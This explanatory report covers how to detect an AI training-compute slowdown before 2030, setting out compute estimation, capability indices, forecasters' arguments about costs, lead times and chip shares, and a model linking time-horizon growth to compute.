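# Detecting a slowdown in AI compute scaling before 2030: the indicators and how early they speak

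## What is a compute-scaling slowdown, and what counts as early detection?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train one AI model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Frontier training runs are among the largest of their time by this measure, and their compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A compute-scaling slowdown, or compute slowdown, is a lasting fall in this growth factor from about 5 to about 2.5 or less. Compute still grows during a slowdown, but more slowly.

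Forecasters care because compute has tracked AI progress better than anything else they can count. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps databases of AI models, chips and data centers, reviewed the trend in 2024 and called compute "the best predictor of broad AI capabilities we have". It put down about two-thirds of the previous decade's improvement in language models to larger scale. (Most public figures on this subject come from Epoch AI, so a mistake in its data would carry over into a lot of other people's forecasts.)

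Whether the pace can hold until 2030 is disputed. In a separate 2024 analysis of the physical limits, Epoch AI judged that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times its estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, would probably be possible by then. It expected electric power to be the first limit reached, and left open whether any company would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars needed.

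### Counting the operations

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues set out the usual method in Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*. It is one multiplication:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × share of that speed in use × training time

Peak speed comes from the chip's data sheet. Nvidia's H100, which serves as the common yardstick, manages about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 16-bit number format. Large runs fall well short of peak because chips sit waiting for memory and for each other, and Epoch AI's *Estimation* puts the typical share at 30 to 50 percent. So take 100,000 H100s that work for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40 percent of peak:

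100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP

This is a realistic size. For one OpenAI run, Epoch AI assumed between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s over 90 to 165 days. The largest known run in Epoch AI's list of key findings is Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The 40 percent figure matches Meta's Llama 3.1 405B run, which performed 4 × 10²⁵ operations. At full speed, its 16,000 H100s would have performed about 10²⁶ in 72 days.

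Growth in compute can come from any of the four factors. Since 2018 the biggest contribution has probably come from more chips per run, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, with longer runs and faster chips also important. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* attributes about a third of the growth since 2020 to longer runs. Outsiders can see the large buildings that big clusters occupy and look up chip speeds in public data sheets, but the length of a run and the share of peak speed are internal company information.

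If a developer publishes the model's size and the amount of training data, Epoch AI prefers to count compute directly. For a standard language model, the total is about six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) times the number of tokens (word pieces) it processes in training. If a developer publishes too little for either method, Epoch AI can estimate compute from the model's benchmark scores. These estimates can't help detect a slowdown, because if scores stalled for some other reason, the estimated compute would stall too. Epoch AI advises excluding such estimates from any analysis of how compute relates to benchmarks.

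### What the compute buys

Pretraining is the first and usually the longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text and other data. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which comes afterwards, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and code, and training reinforces whatever led to correct answers. RLVR is central to reasoning models, which work through long intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. The intermediate steps also require more inference compute, which is the compute used to run a finished model.

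A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates a model's prediction error to its size, data and training compute. The best-known ones, by Kaplan and colleagues (2020) and Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), are power laws. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in compute, for example, shrinks the part of the error that training can remove by roughly the same fraction. These curves work best within one family of models. Across families, compute predicts benchmark scores less well because the data and methods also differ. Some of those differences are algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach the same capability with less training compute.

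Prediction error is not what most people mean by capability, so forecasters lean on two other measures. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score per model, which Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index describes as a combination of 41 benchmarks. The method comes from educational testing, where students may sit different exams. In Epoch AI's *Methodology* the expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

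$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability (its ECI), $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ is how sharply the benchmark separates models near that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. The scale itself is arbitrary. Epoch AI fixed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a score of 160 means nothing alone, while a change in the slope of the best scores over time means faster or slower progress.

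METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI systems can do on their own, measures the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate. This length is called the time horizon, and it is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human, not by how long the AI takes. A 50 percent horizon of two hours means that METR expects the model to succeed half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses mostly software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a gain of 5 points on the ECI corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon when the ECI launched.

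### Three growth rates to keep apart

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on November 5, 2026, contains three rates that are easy to confuse.

| What grows | Rate | Since | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute of frontier language models | about 5× a year | 2020 | 5.2 months |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | about 2.5× a year | 2024 | 9 months |
| Best ECI score | 14 points a year | September 2024 | none (the growth is linear) |

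The training figure is for single runs, and its 90 percent interval is 4× to 6×. The chip figure covers new supply for all buyers and purposes, including inference for customers. The ECI figure is in points, so comparing it with the others requires an assumption about how many points a given multiple of compute adds.

Chip sales now grow 2.5× a year, which is also the threshold for a compute slowdown in training runs. The chip figure alone does not mean that a slowdown has begun. If runs grow 5× a year and the supply of chips grows 2.5×, the largest run uses twice as large a share of the world's chip time each year. The share can still grow for now. In January 2026 The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported a world total of more than 15 million H100-equivalents, a unit that expresses different chips as multiples of one H100. At 40 percent of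 peak for 100 days, that many chips could do about 5 × 10²⁸ operations, around a hundred times the Grok 4 run. But a share of 1 percent that doubles every year would reach 100 percent in under seven years, and no single company has all the chips. Once the share stops rising, the largest runs can grow only about 2.5× a year if chip supply still grows as it does now, so 2.5× is a sensible threshold.

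### Four events with one name

People say "slowdown" of at least four different things.

The compute stock, which is all the AI chips that a company or the world has in operation at a given time, can grow more slowly. This may not affect the size of the largest training runs for a while, because a developer can move chips from other work to train a bigger model.

The largest runs can grow more slowly, which is the compute slowdown proper. Start from the worked run of 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and let the growth factor drop from 5 to 2.5:

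| Years after the change | Largest run at 5× a year (FLOP) | Largest run at 2.5× a year (FLOP) | Shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | none |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁷ | 8.6 × 10²⁶ | 2-fold |
| 2 | 8.6 × 10²⁷ | 2.2 × 10²⁷ | 4-fold |
| 3 | 4.3 × 10²⁸ | 5.4 × 10²⁷ | 8-fold |

Even on the slower path, the largest run would grow almost 16-fold in three years, so developers would still be announcing record runs. But growth that used to take twelve months would take about twenty-one.

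The returns to compute can also fall. Under a power law, each additional FLOP always improves a model less than the one before, even when scaling is on trend, so the event to watch for is a tenfold increase in compute that improves a model by less than the fitted curve predicted. This could happen in pretraining or in RLVR while budgets are still growing at full speed.

Finally, capability scores can rise more slowly, which is what most people have in mind. Fewer chips, smaller runs, poorer returns or weaker algorithmic progress could each cause this. The effect of a compute slowdown alone on the ECI depends on how much of the present gain comes from training compute. Suppose, for illustration, that every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. A drop in yearly compute growth from 5× to 2.5× is a drop from 0.7 to 0.4 powers of ten. If compute accounted for the entire gain,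 the ECI frontier would slow from 14 points a year to about 8. If compute accounts for two-thirds, as in Epoch AI's older estimate for language models, and nothing else changes, it would slow to about 10. That estimate predates reasoning models, so the figure of 10 is a rough guide at best.

Compute growth and capability progress do not always slow together. Growth in the computing power of chips sold per quarter fell from roughly 6× a year in 2023 to about 2.5× from 2024 on, a bigger drop than the one that defines a compute slowdown. Over much the same period, the best ECI scores began to rise faster. Epoch AI measured a rise of about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, and noted that the change roughly coincided with reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning. Anyone using the chip figure to forecast capability would have wrongly predicted slower progress.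 Delay may explain part of this, since chips from the 2023 surge went on to train later models.

### Early detection and its two errors

Early detection means a warning that arrives before capability growth visibly slows, such as before the ECI flattens. The warning has to come from a leading indicator, a measurement that changes before what it predicts. Such indicators may exist because computing capacity has a long lead time, the time between the decision to build it and its use. A gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI's figures, so a decision not to build one can be visible well before it reduces the size of any model.

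A false alarm is a warning of a slowdown that isn't happening, and a forecaster who believes it will push expected dates for advanced AI too far out. Those dates will be too early if the forecaster misses a real slowdown because no warning came in time. Acting on weaker evidence leads to fewer missed slowdowns but more false alarms, and only better data reduces both.

Chip sales presented this choice in the autumn of 2026. Epoch AI found some evidence that growth had slowed further since 2024, but it was not statistically significant. The apparent slowdown could also have reflected a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had started to ship its new Rubin chips but had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of its July quarter. Within a week of the chip-sales analysis, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the computing power of the TPUs (Google's AI chips) shipped by Broadcom had doubled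 from the second quarter to the third. An alarm in October would probably have been premature, although one supplier's good quarter doesn't rule out a wider slowdown.

Misses are also easy, because compute estimates are imprecise relative to the change. A year after growth falls from 5× to 2.5× a year, the largest run is half its expected size. Epoch AI grades its compute estimates by their 90 percent intervals, which extend a factor of 3 either way for the best grade, 10 for the middle grade and about 31 for the loosest. GPT-4 falls in the loosest grade because its estimate rests on secondhand reports. With a single middle-grade estimate, a halved growth rate could therefore go undetected for three years. A trend fitted to many models is more reliable because individual errors partly cancel, but it needs models from both before and after the break. Epoch AI had this problem when it looked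 for an acceleration on a coding benchmark called WeirdML V2. It found none, but warned that about one year of earlier data gave "limited statistical power to detect a break".

There is one well-studied precedent. In a 2024 review, Epoch AI found strong evidence that growth in frontier training compute had slowed around 2018, to about 4.2× a year. Even six years later, the 80 percent interval for the date ran from October 2016 to August 2019. The new growth rate was also uncertain, and fell to 3.3× if the analysts included AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two game-playing systems that used unusual amounts of compute. Epoch AI had first reported slower growth among the largest models in a February 2022 paper, about four years after the slowdown. A fall to 2.5× would be larger and so easier to detect, but with the same delay, a slowdown that began in 2027 would not be reported until after 2030.

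## Why might compute growth slow before 2030?

Nothing physical grows 5× a year for long, so the dispute is about when compute growth will slow. The published arguments for a slowdown this decade concern money, construction time, the length of training runs and the world's supply of chips. These arguments overlap a good deal, because enough money spent early enough would ease all four constraints.

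### What the next training system costs

Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, takes the trend across three training systems and extends it to 2030. A training system is all the chips that train one model together, and each of the three has a newer generation of Nvidia chips than the last.

| Year | Training system | Speed (FLOP per second) | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
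| 2022 | about 24,000 A100 chips (GPT-4) | 7.2 × 10¹⁸ | not given |
| 2024 | about 100,000 H100 chips (Grok 3, GPT-4.5) | 10²⁰ | $4–5 billion |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips (OpenAI's site at Abilene) | 1.1 × 10²¹ | $22–28 billion |
| 2028 | projection | 1.5 × 10²² | $140 billion |
| 2030 | projection | not given | $770 billion |

Speed rose about 160-fold in the first four years, or 3.55× a year. Training compute has grown faster, at 5× a year, because runs have also been getting about 1.4× longer each year (3.55 × 1.4 ≈ 5).

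The systems' cost rose 2.35× a year, and a dollar bought about 1.42 times as much speed each year. Nesov called a cost of $140 billion in 2028 "still borderline plausible" but thought $770 billion in 2030 out of reach unless AI had become far more capable by then. Once spending stops rising, growth comes only from cheaper computing and drops to about 1.4× a year. The systems would have become about 2,000 times faster between 2022 and 2028, but at 1.4× a year the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

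The best reply came in the comments, from a reader who counted chips instead of dollars. In that version, compute grows with the performance of each square millimetre of chip (1.35× a year), the area that factories produce (1.65×) and the share that goes to one training run (1.5×). After spending levels off, the share stops growing, but factories might still add 1.3× a year and chips might still improve 1.2×, which makes 1.56×. The reader suspected that Nvidia's profit margins explained part of the gap, since Nesov's prices include them and a weaker market would shrink them. Nesov answered that margins are at most about 60 percent of a system's cost, so that removing them entirely would save 2.8 of the 22 or so years, once. He did accept that AI companies would go on getting richer, perhaps enough to raise investment 1.1× a year. Since 1.1 × 1.4 is about 1.55, the two methods ended up in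 the same place, with the second 2,000-fold complete around 2045. (Nesov expected a crash in the early 2030s and a recovery from a lower base, not a smooth 1.55×. He also said that he didn't particularly expect the whole scenario, which assumes that RLVR disappoints and nothing else replaces it.)

Another commenter countered that chip companies fund research from sales, so if spending on chips stopped growing, the 1.4× factor might shrink too.

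Whether the floor is 1.4× or 1.55× hardly matters for detection, because both are far below 2.5×. More importantly, a compute slowdown can begin while spending is still growing. Epoch AI now estimates that chip performance per dollar has improved by 1.49× a year since 2023. Dividing 2.5 by 1.49 gives about 1.7, so if runs stay the same length, a slowdown starts once spending on the largest systems grows by less than about 70 percent a year. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the capital spending of the largest cloud companies has been growing at about that rate, so a frontier developer whose budget only kept up with the industry would already be in a slowdown.

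Spending on compute has grown faster than a sceptic in 2025 might have guessed. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure. That covers all of the company's computing for the year, so it isn't directly comparable with the price of building one system, but it makes a $140 billion system in 2028 look less implausible. A $770 billion system in 2030 still looks very hard to fund, since it would cost most of what Epoch AI expected the world to spend on AI capital in 2026, which was close to $1 trillion.

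The size of data center sites may limit compute growth before budgets do. Nesov wrote in the comments that he saw more evidence of 2-gigawatt systems in 2028 than of the 5-gigawatt systems the trend requires. With the same chips, a 2-gigawatt system would have 40 percent of the on-trend speed, and growth from 2026 to 2028 would be about 2.2× a year. Meta's Hyperion, the largest site that Epoch AI mentioned in November 2026, should have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, compared with 15 million for Nesov's on-trend 2028 system. This is consistent with his doubts but not conclusive, because developers can train across several sites.

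### Longer waits for bigger projects

A data center that takes two years to build doesn't slow growth by itself, because a company can order the next one before the last one opens. Growth suffers if the waits get longer, or if investors won't pay for the next step until they have seen the returns from the previous one. Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho argued for Epoch AI in 2025 that both would happen. They listed what a developer has to do at each level of spending on compute:

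| Main constraint | Spending on compute | Lead time (years) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Renting chips | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 0.5 |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 |
| Building a very large data center or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 |
| Upgrading a chip factory (a fab) | $30 billion | 2 |
| Building an advanced fab from scratch | $300 billion | 4–5 |

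Spending rises about 10,000-fold from top to bottom, and the wait rises by four or five years. They therefore use the rule that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the wait.

Their example is OpenAI, which they credited with a compute stock worth more than $15 billion, growing 2.2× a year. On trend it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, and with longer lead times around 2035. Five years is a surprisingly big delay, since $15 billion to $1 trillion is less than two tenfold steps. It arises because the delays accumulate, and a rough reconstruction shows how. Growth of 2.2× is 0.34 of a tenfold step (on a logarithmic scale), so each expansion adds 0.34 years to the wait for the next one. Five expansions then take

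5 + 0.34 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) ≈ 10 years

instead of five. This works only if every expansion waits for the one before it. If the projects overlapped completely, the delay would be under two years. So the forecast depends at least as much on how patient investors are as on how long construction takes.

Edelman and Ho acknowledged weak points in their argument. They thought it plausible that a tenfold increase adds only four months, rather than their baseline, which they give as about a year in one place and eight months in another. With four months, the same reconstruction gives a trillion-dollar cluster in about 2032. xAI built its Colossus data center, with over 100,000 H100s, in 122 days, while such projects normally take one to two years. Companies can also apply for permits before they have the money, and a government could pay to speed up the whole process. But Edelman and Ho expected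 Hyperion to take four or five years and open in late 2029 or 2030. Epoch AI's newer figure of January 2028, mentioned above, is much earlier, which somewhat weakens their case.

The model also describes a company's compute stock rather than its largest training run. Edelman and Ho thought developers could keep training compute growing 5× a year for another one or two years by moving chips from other work into training. If they are right, the pressure to slow the growth of training runs would begin in 2026 or 2027.

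OpenAI's record since then shows little slowdown. Epoch AI reports that the company's data center capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Its compute spending was set to triple in 2026, compared with 2.2× growth in the model. One hint of a slowdown is OpenAI's internal forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If this means 12 gigawatts, power capacity would grow 2.5× a year instead of 3×. With better chips, computing power would still grow about 3.3× a year.

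### The nine-month run

Part of past growth came from longer runs, and there is a reason why runs can't lengthen indefinitely. Suppose a developer wants to finish a model on a fixed date. A run that lasts *T* years has to start *T* years earlier, with the chips and methods of that time. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate *g*, the value of the run in finishing-day terms is proportional to

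$$T e^{-gT}$$

which is greatest when $T = 1/g$. A developer who trains for longer than this would do better to start later with better tools.

Epoch AI used growth rates of 3× a year for algorithmic progress and 1.35× a year for hardware performance per dollar. These give *g* = ln(3 × 1.35) ≈ 1.40 and *T* ≈ 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. This simplified calculation reproduces Epoch AI's central estimate, which has a 90 percent interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. The interval is wide mainly because the pace of algorithmic progress is uncertain (Epoch AI's range was 2× to 6× a year).

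Across 38 frontier language models, the length of training runs had grown 1.4× a year since 2020. At that rate, run length would reach the limit in May 2027, with a 90 percent interval of August 2025 to September 2029. A draft Epoch AI calculation that allowed runs of a full year gave a date of March 2029.

If training runs stop getting longer and everything else continues, training compute will still grow about 3.6× a year (5 ÷ 1.4), which is slower than 5× but not a compute slowdown. (By the same arithmetic, longer runs account for closer to a fifth of the growth since 2020 than the third Epoch AI attributes to them.) Developers could also make up the difference with more chips, and Epoch AI thinks that with some engineering effort they could add newly delivered chips mid-run.

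Runs may also have stopped lengthening some time ago. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, mentions recent reports that frontier runs had settled at about two months. If so, May 2027 is the wrong date, and developers can still lengthen their runs. Going from two months to 8.6 would multiply training compute by 4.3 with no new chips, a one-time gain equal to nearly a year of growth at the present rate.

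### A growing share of the world's chips

How soon the largest run's rising share of the world's chips meets a ceiling depends on where it starts. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a single frontier run used about 2.5 percent of installed capacity while it was under way. Take that as the start, and let training compute grow 5× a year and installed capacity 2.5×. How fast the share rises then depends on the length of the runs:

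| Year | Share if run length stays fixed | Share if runs lengthen 1.4× a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 2026 | 5% | 3.6% |
| 2027 | 10% | 5.1% |
| 2028 | 20% | 7.3% |
| 2029 | 40% | 10% |
| 2030 | 80% | 15% |

No developer could put close to 80 percent of the world's AI compute into one run. In its 2024 study of physical limits, Epoch AI guessed that the best-supplied company might hold 33 percent of AI data center power and use 80 percent of that for a single run, or 26 percent of the total. With runs of fixed length, the trend passes this ceiling in early 2029. The present ceiling is lower. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025 for research, training and inference combined. A run that took half of that would use 5 to 7.5 percent, a level the trend passes in 2026 or 2027 in the fixed-length column.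 To stay on trend after that, OpenAI would have to increase its share of the world's chips.

OpenAI's computing power has grown about 4× a year, while the world's roughly tripled in 2025. Epoch AI's illustration from May 2026 starts with OpenAI and Anthropic together holding 20 percent of the world's computing power. If theirs keeps growing 4× a year and the world's grows 3×, their share doubles in 2.5 years and reaches about 80 percent within five. With the newer figure of 2.5× for the world's growth, they reach 80 percent in about three years, in the spring of 2029.

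After that, the leading developers' compute could grow only as fast as chip production. According to Epoch AI, sustaining 4× growth a year would then require the world to more than double its AI capital spending annually, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Two doublings would bring spending to $4 trillion by 2029, or close to 4 percent of current gross world product. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI has begun to speed up economic growth dramatically, and concludes that the scaling of compute "is not sustainable unless the world fundamentally changes soon".

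Nesov objected that one company's share of the chip market is a ratio of two unrelated numbers, at least until it gets extreme. That is fair for 2025, when the shares were small, but less so for a trend that reaches extremes within four years. A better objection is that chip supply can accelerate. The commenter who counted chips estimated that AI used only 5 to 10 percent of the most advanced production at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most leading chips, so AI companies can outbid its other customers for a while. Once they have taken that capacity, more supply requires new fabs and the four- to five-year wait for them.

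This seems to be the strongest argument for a slowdown because it doesn't depend on anyone losing confidence in AI. The timing is less certain than the reasoning, since companies don't publish how they divide their chips between training and other uses.

### The case for continuation

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that training compute, which has grown 4–5× a year since 2010, should be expected to keep growing at that rate unless something specific stops it, and it finds no such obstacle. A training run of 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030 would need about 10 gigawatts, which developers could spread over several sites and supply partly with solar panels and batteries or with off-grid gas plants. The hardware would cost about $200 billion, but if revenue at the largest AI developers kept growing 2–3× a year, it would reach hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. Spending plans already fitted the trend until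 2028. Epoch AI expects human-written text to run short but thinks other kinds of data can replace it.

The report also lists what could break the trend: a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, a recession or war, and shortages of chips or energy. Epoch AI concedes that training runs beyond a few gigawatts may be logistically impossible by 2030. Large-scale automation of AI research could also change the trend, though it might well speed growth up.

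Much of the disagreement with Nesov comes from one number. Epoch AI found that the hardware cost of leading clusters grew 1.9× a year, and Nesov used 2.35×. Starting from $25 billion in 2026, growth of 1.9× gives about $330 billion in 2030, less than half of his $770 billion. The newer data lean towards Nesov. *AI in 2030* had the cost of training a frontier model growing 2.5× a year, and Epoch AI's November 2026 update has 3.5×. (This is the cost of a run, not of the whole cluster, so the comparison is loose.)

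The feasible future in *AI in 2030* may also be slower than it looks. A run of 10²⁹ FLOP would be 200 times as large as the Grok 4 run of July 2025. To get there in five years, the largest run has to grow only 2.9× a year, not much above the threshold for a slowdown. Growth of 5× a year from Grok 4 would lead to about 1.6 × 10³⁰ by mid-2030, eight times the run that Epoch AI judged likely to be possible in 2024. That study gave wide ranges for what each resource would allow by 2030:

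| Resource | Largest possible run in 2030 (FLOP) |
| --- | --- |
| Power at a single campus | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across many sites in the US | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays inside the computation | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

A run of 1.6 × 10³⁰ is out of reach for a single campus and near the top of the range for distributed power. So growth could fall below 5× before 2030 even if Epoch AI is right that very large runs are feasible. The gap could be smaller, because Grok 4 may be an unusually large run for its date and the estimate of its compute is uncertain.

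In May 2026, Epoch AI wrote in an analysis of compute shares that the trend was unsustainable without an economic transformation. In the November update of its trends page, it still said that growth in compute, power and spending appeared set to continue through 2030. Both views can be right only if AI starts to pay for itself on a very large scale within about three years.

The dates below come from the arguments above and are rough.

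| Cause | Expected date | First place it would show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spending on the largest systems grows less than about 70 percent a year | 2028–2030 | Capital-spending plans and chip orders |
| Longer lead times, with investors who wait for returns | 2026–2027 for training runs | Opening dates of planned data centers |
| Runs reach their longest useful length | About May 2027, possibly already past; not enough alone | Start and end dates of runs, which companies rarely publish |
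| Leading developers can't increase their share of the world's chips | 2027–2029 | Developers' capacity growth falls towards the growth of chip sales |
| Not enough power for runs of several gigawatts | By 2030 | Grid connections and power contracts for planned sites |
| Loss of investor confidence, or tight regulation | Any time | Financing terms, cancelled orders and draft laws |

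## How long before AI progress slows would the signs appear?

Most of the causes above would show up in budgets, building sites or chip orders before they affected test scores. The amount of warning depends on two delays. A spending decision takes years to affect a trained model, and overall progress takes even longer to slow because better methods keep arriving for a while after compute growth falls.

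### From a spending decision to a test score

Building data centers and power plants takes the most time. At Abilene in Texas, the developer Crusoe aimed to reach 1.2 gigawatts in 2026, two years after construction began, according to Edelman and Ho's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, published by Epoch AI. Power plants can take longer, and the largest in the US have historically taken two to six years to build. When a chip factory upgrades, the new machines alone, mostly from the Dutch company ASML, take 12 to 18 months to arrive.

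Large chip orders take tens of weeks to arrive, and Meta needed six months for an expansion of 10,000 A100s. The buyer then has to install the chips, which took CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, about three months in May 2025 but only weeks by the end of that year. Nvidia may record a sale while the chips are still on their way to a server manufacturer, so Epoch AI allows one or two quarters between sale and use. Because the market is growing fast, this delay greatly reduces the estimate of chips in use. Customers had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but only about 16 million would have been running with a one-quarter delay and 12 million with a two-quarter delay.

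The training run comes next, and Epoch AI's *AI in 2040* gives three to six months as a reasonable length. Companies then take a few more months to release the model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) matches companies' compute spending to the models they released one quarter later. Benchmark scores usually follow the release within days or weeks.

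Adding up the time between each step and the score gives a rough warning time for that step. The table assumes that construction takes two years, chips arrive when the building is ready, and a model is released three months after its training run ends.

| Event | Time to the next event | Warning before the first score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Construction of a gigawatt-scale site starts | 24 months | 33–39 months |
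| Chip sale | 3–6 months | 9–15 months |
| Training run starts | 3–6 months | 6–9 months |
| Training run ends | about 3 months | about 3 months |
| Release | days or weeks | days or weeks |

If companies start too few gigawatt-scale sites in January 2027, the first affected model's scores would appear between about October 2029 and April 2030. The delay could be shorter because large sites open one building at a time, or longer if developers take time to learn to use a new site. A commenter under the LessWrong post *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* expected the effects of the one-gigawatt sites of 2026 to show up in models trained on them through 2027.

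The earliest signs are the weakest evidence, because a developer that doesn't start building a data center in 2027 can still rent one in 2029. A training run's size is more or less settled by the time it starts, but outsiders rarely know when that is, and at most nine months of warning remain by then.

### Why horizon growth might follow compute growth

The table covers the first affected model. For progress as a whole, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, offer a model with two equations. In the first, the time horizon *Y* depends on training compute *C* multiplied by an algorithmic multiplier *A*:

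$$Y = F(AC)$$

The product *AC* is called effective compute. If *A* triples, a run achieves what would have taken three times the compute with the old methods.

The other equation describes how methods improve:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta} E^{\lambda}$$

Here *E* is experimental compute, which researchers use to try out ideas. The exponent λ measures how strongly extra experiments speed up research, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

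The main result takes three steps, where *g* stands for a growth rate on a logarithmic scale.

1. Suppose that 1 percent more effective compute lengthens the horizon by γ percent. The growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its factors, so $g_Y = \gamma (g_C + g_A)$.
2. Dividing the equation for methods by *A* shows that $g_A$ is proportional to $E^{\lambda} / A^{\beta}$. More experiments raise this rate, and past progress lowers it because the easy ideas have gone. The rate is steady only when the two effects balance, which means $g_A = (\lambda/\beta)\, g_E$.
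3. If training and experiments keep constant shares of a developer's research and development (R&D) compute, both grow at the same rate *g* as the total. Then

$$g_Y = \gamma \left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) g$$

Whitfill and colleagues observe that the time horizon and OpenAI's R&D compute both grew at roughly constant rates up to 2025. This is possible only if γ was also constant, so *F* must have been a power law. If *F* remains a power law, the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to that of compute, so halving compute growth would also halve horizon growth.

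The paper estimates γ at about 0.454 and takes λ/β ≈ 0.95 from earlier work on OpenAI. This gives 0.454 × (1 + 0.95) ≈ 0.89, so the time horizon grows almost as fast as compute. If compute growth slows from 5× to 2.5× a year, the logarithmic growth rate falls to 57 percent of its old value (ln 2.5 ÷ ln 5). The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and at the lower rate it would double about every twelve.

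### The check on Llama and Qwen

If γ is constant, models that share their methods but differ in compute should lie on a straight line when both compute and time horizon are on logarithmic scales, and the slope should be the same for every family of models. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which both come in several sizes. They inferred time horizons from benchmark scores, and also ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though somewhat less carefully than METR usually does.

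A single slope fitted all 30 data points well, explaining about 91 percent of the variation that remained after each combination of model family and benchmark was given its own starting level (R² = 0.906). The trend flattened for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, so larger models had less data relative to their size. To correct for this, the researchers replaced each model's actual compute with the least compute that could have reached the same prediction error, according to the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues. This raised R² to 0.949.

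The fit holds over about four powers of ten, but it comes from only two families, and Whitfill and colleagues don't consider it decisive. It also tests only half of the theory. Because methods are the same within a family, it can't show whether experimental compute drives algorithmic progress, which is the more doubtful half.

A curve with diminishing returns to compute fitted slightly better still, with an R² of 0.972. Under this curve, a slowdown would delay milestones more, because each one takes more compute to reach.

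### Forecasts under OpenAI's spending plan

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, which *The Information* reported in September 2025. They assumed that compute per dollar would keep growing at its 2018–2025 rate. On these assumptions, compute grows at about its old pace until roughly 2028 and then more slowly.

| Milestone | Effect of the compute slowdown |
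| --- | --- |
| One-week tasks at 50 percent reliability | about 2 years later (7 years with falling returns) |
| One-month tasks at 50 percent reliability | 2033 instead of 2029 |
| One-month tasks at 80 percent reliability | 7 years later than on trend |

Harder milestones slip further because more of the doublings they need come after the break. The doubling time worked out above rises from seven months to about twelve, so each doubling remaining at the break adds around five months. A milestone four doublings away would slip by less than two years, and one twelve doublings away by more than five. A forecaster who learns of a coming slowdown therefore has little reason to change the dates of near milestones but strong reason to change those of distant ones.

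The calendar dates are outdated. OpenAI has since revised its spending plans, and progress has been faster than the seven-month trend. At 5 ECI points per doubling, the recent ECI trend would mean a doubling about every four months. Growth in frontier training compute didn't speed up to match. This also weakens the argument for proportionality, which relies on both growth rates having been constant. The lengths of the delays are probably more useful than the dates, although they too depend on the pace of progress before the break.

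### If compute is not the bottleneck

In this model, algorithmic progress depends only on experimental compute, not on researchers, human or AI. Whitfill and colleagues point out that this rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI methods, the improved systems do research faster, and progress accelerates without new chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* warns that this feedback loop could make AI progress extremely fast.

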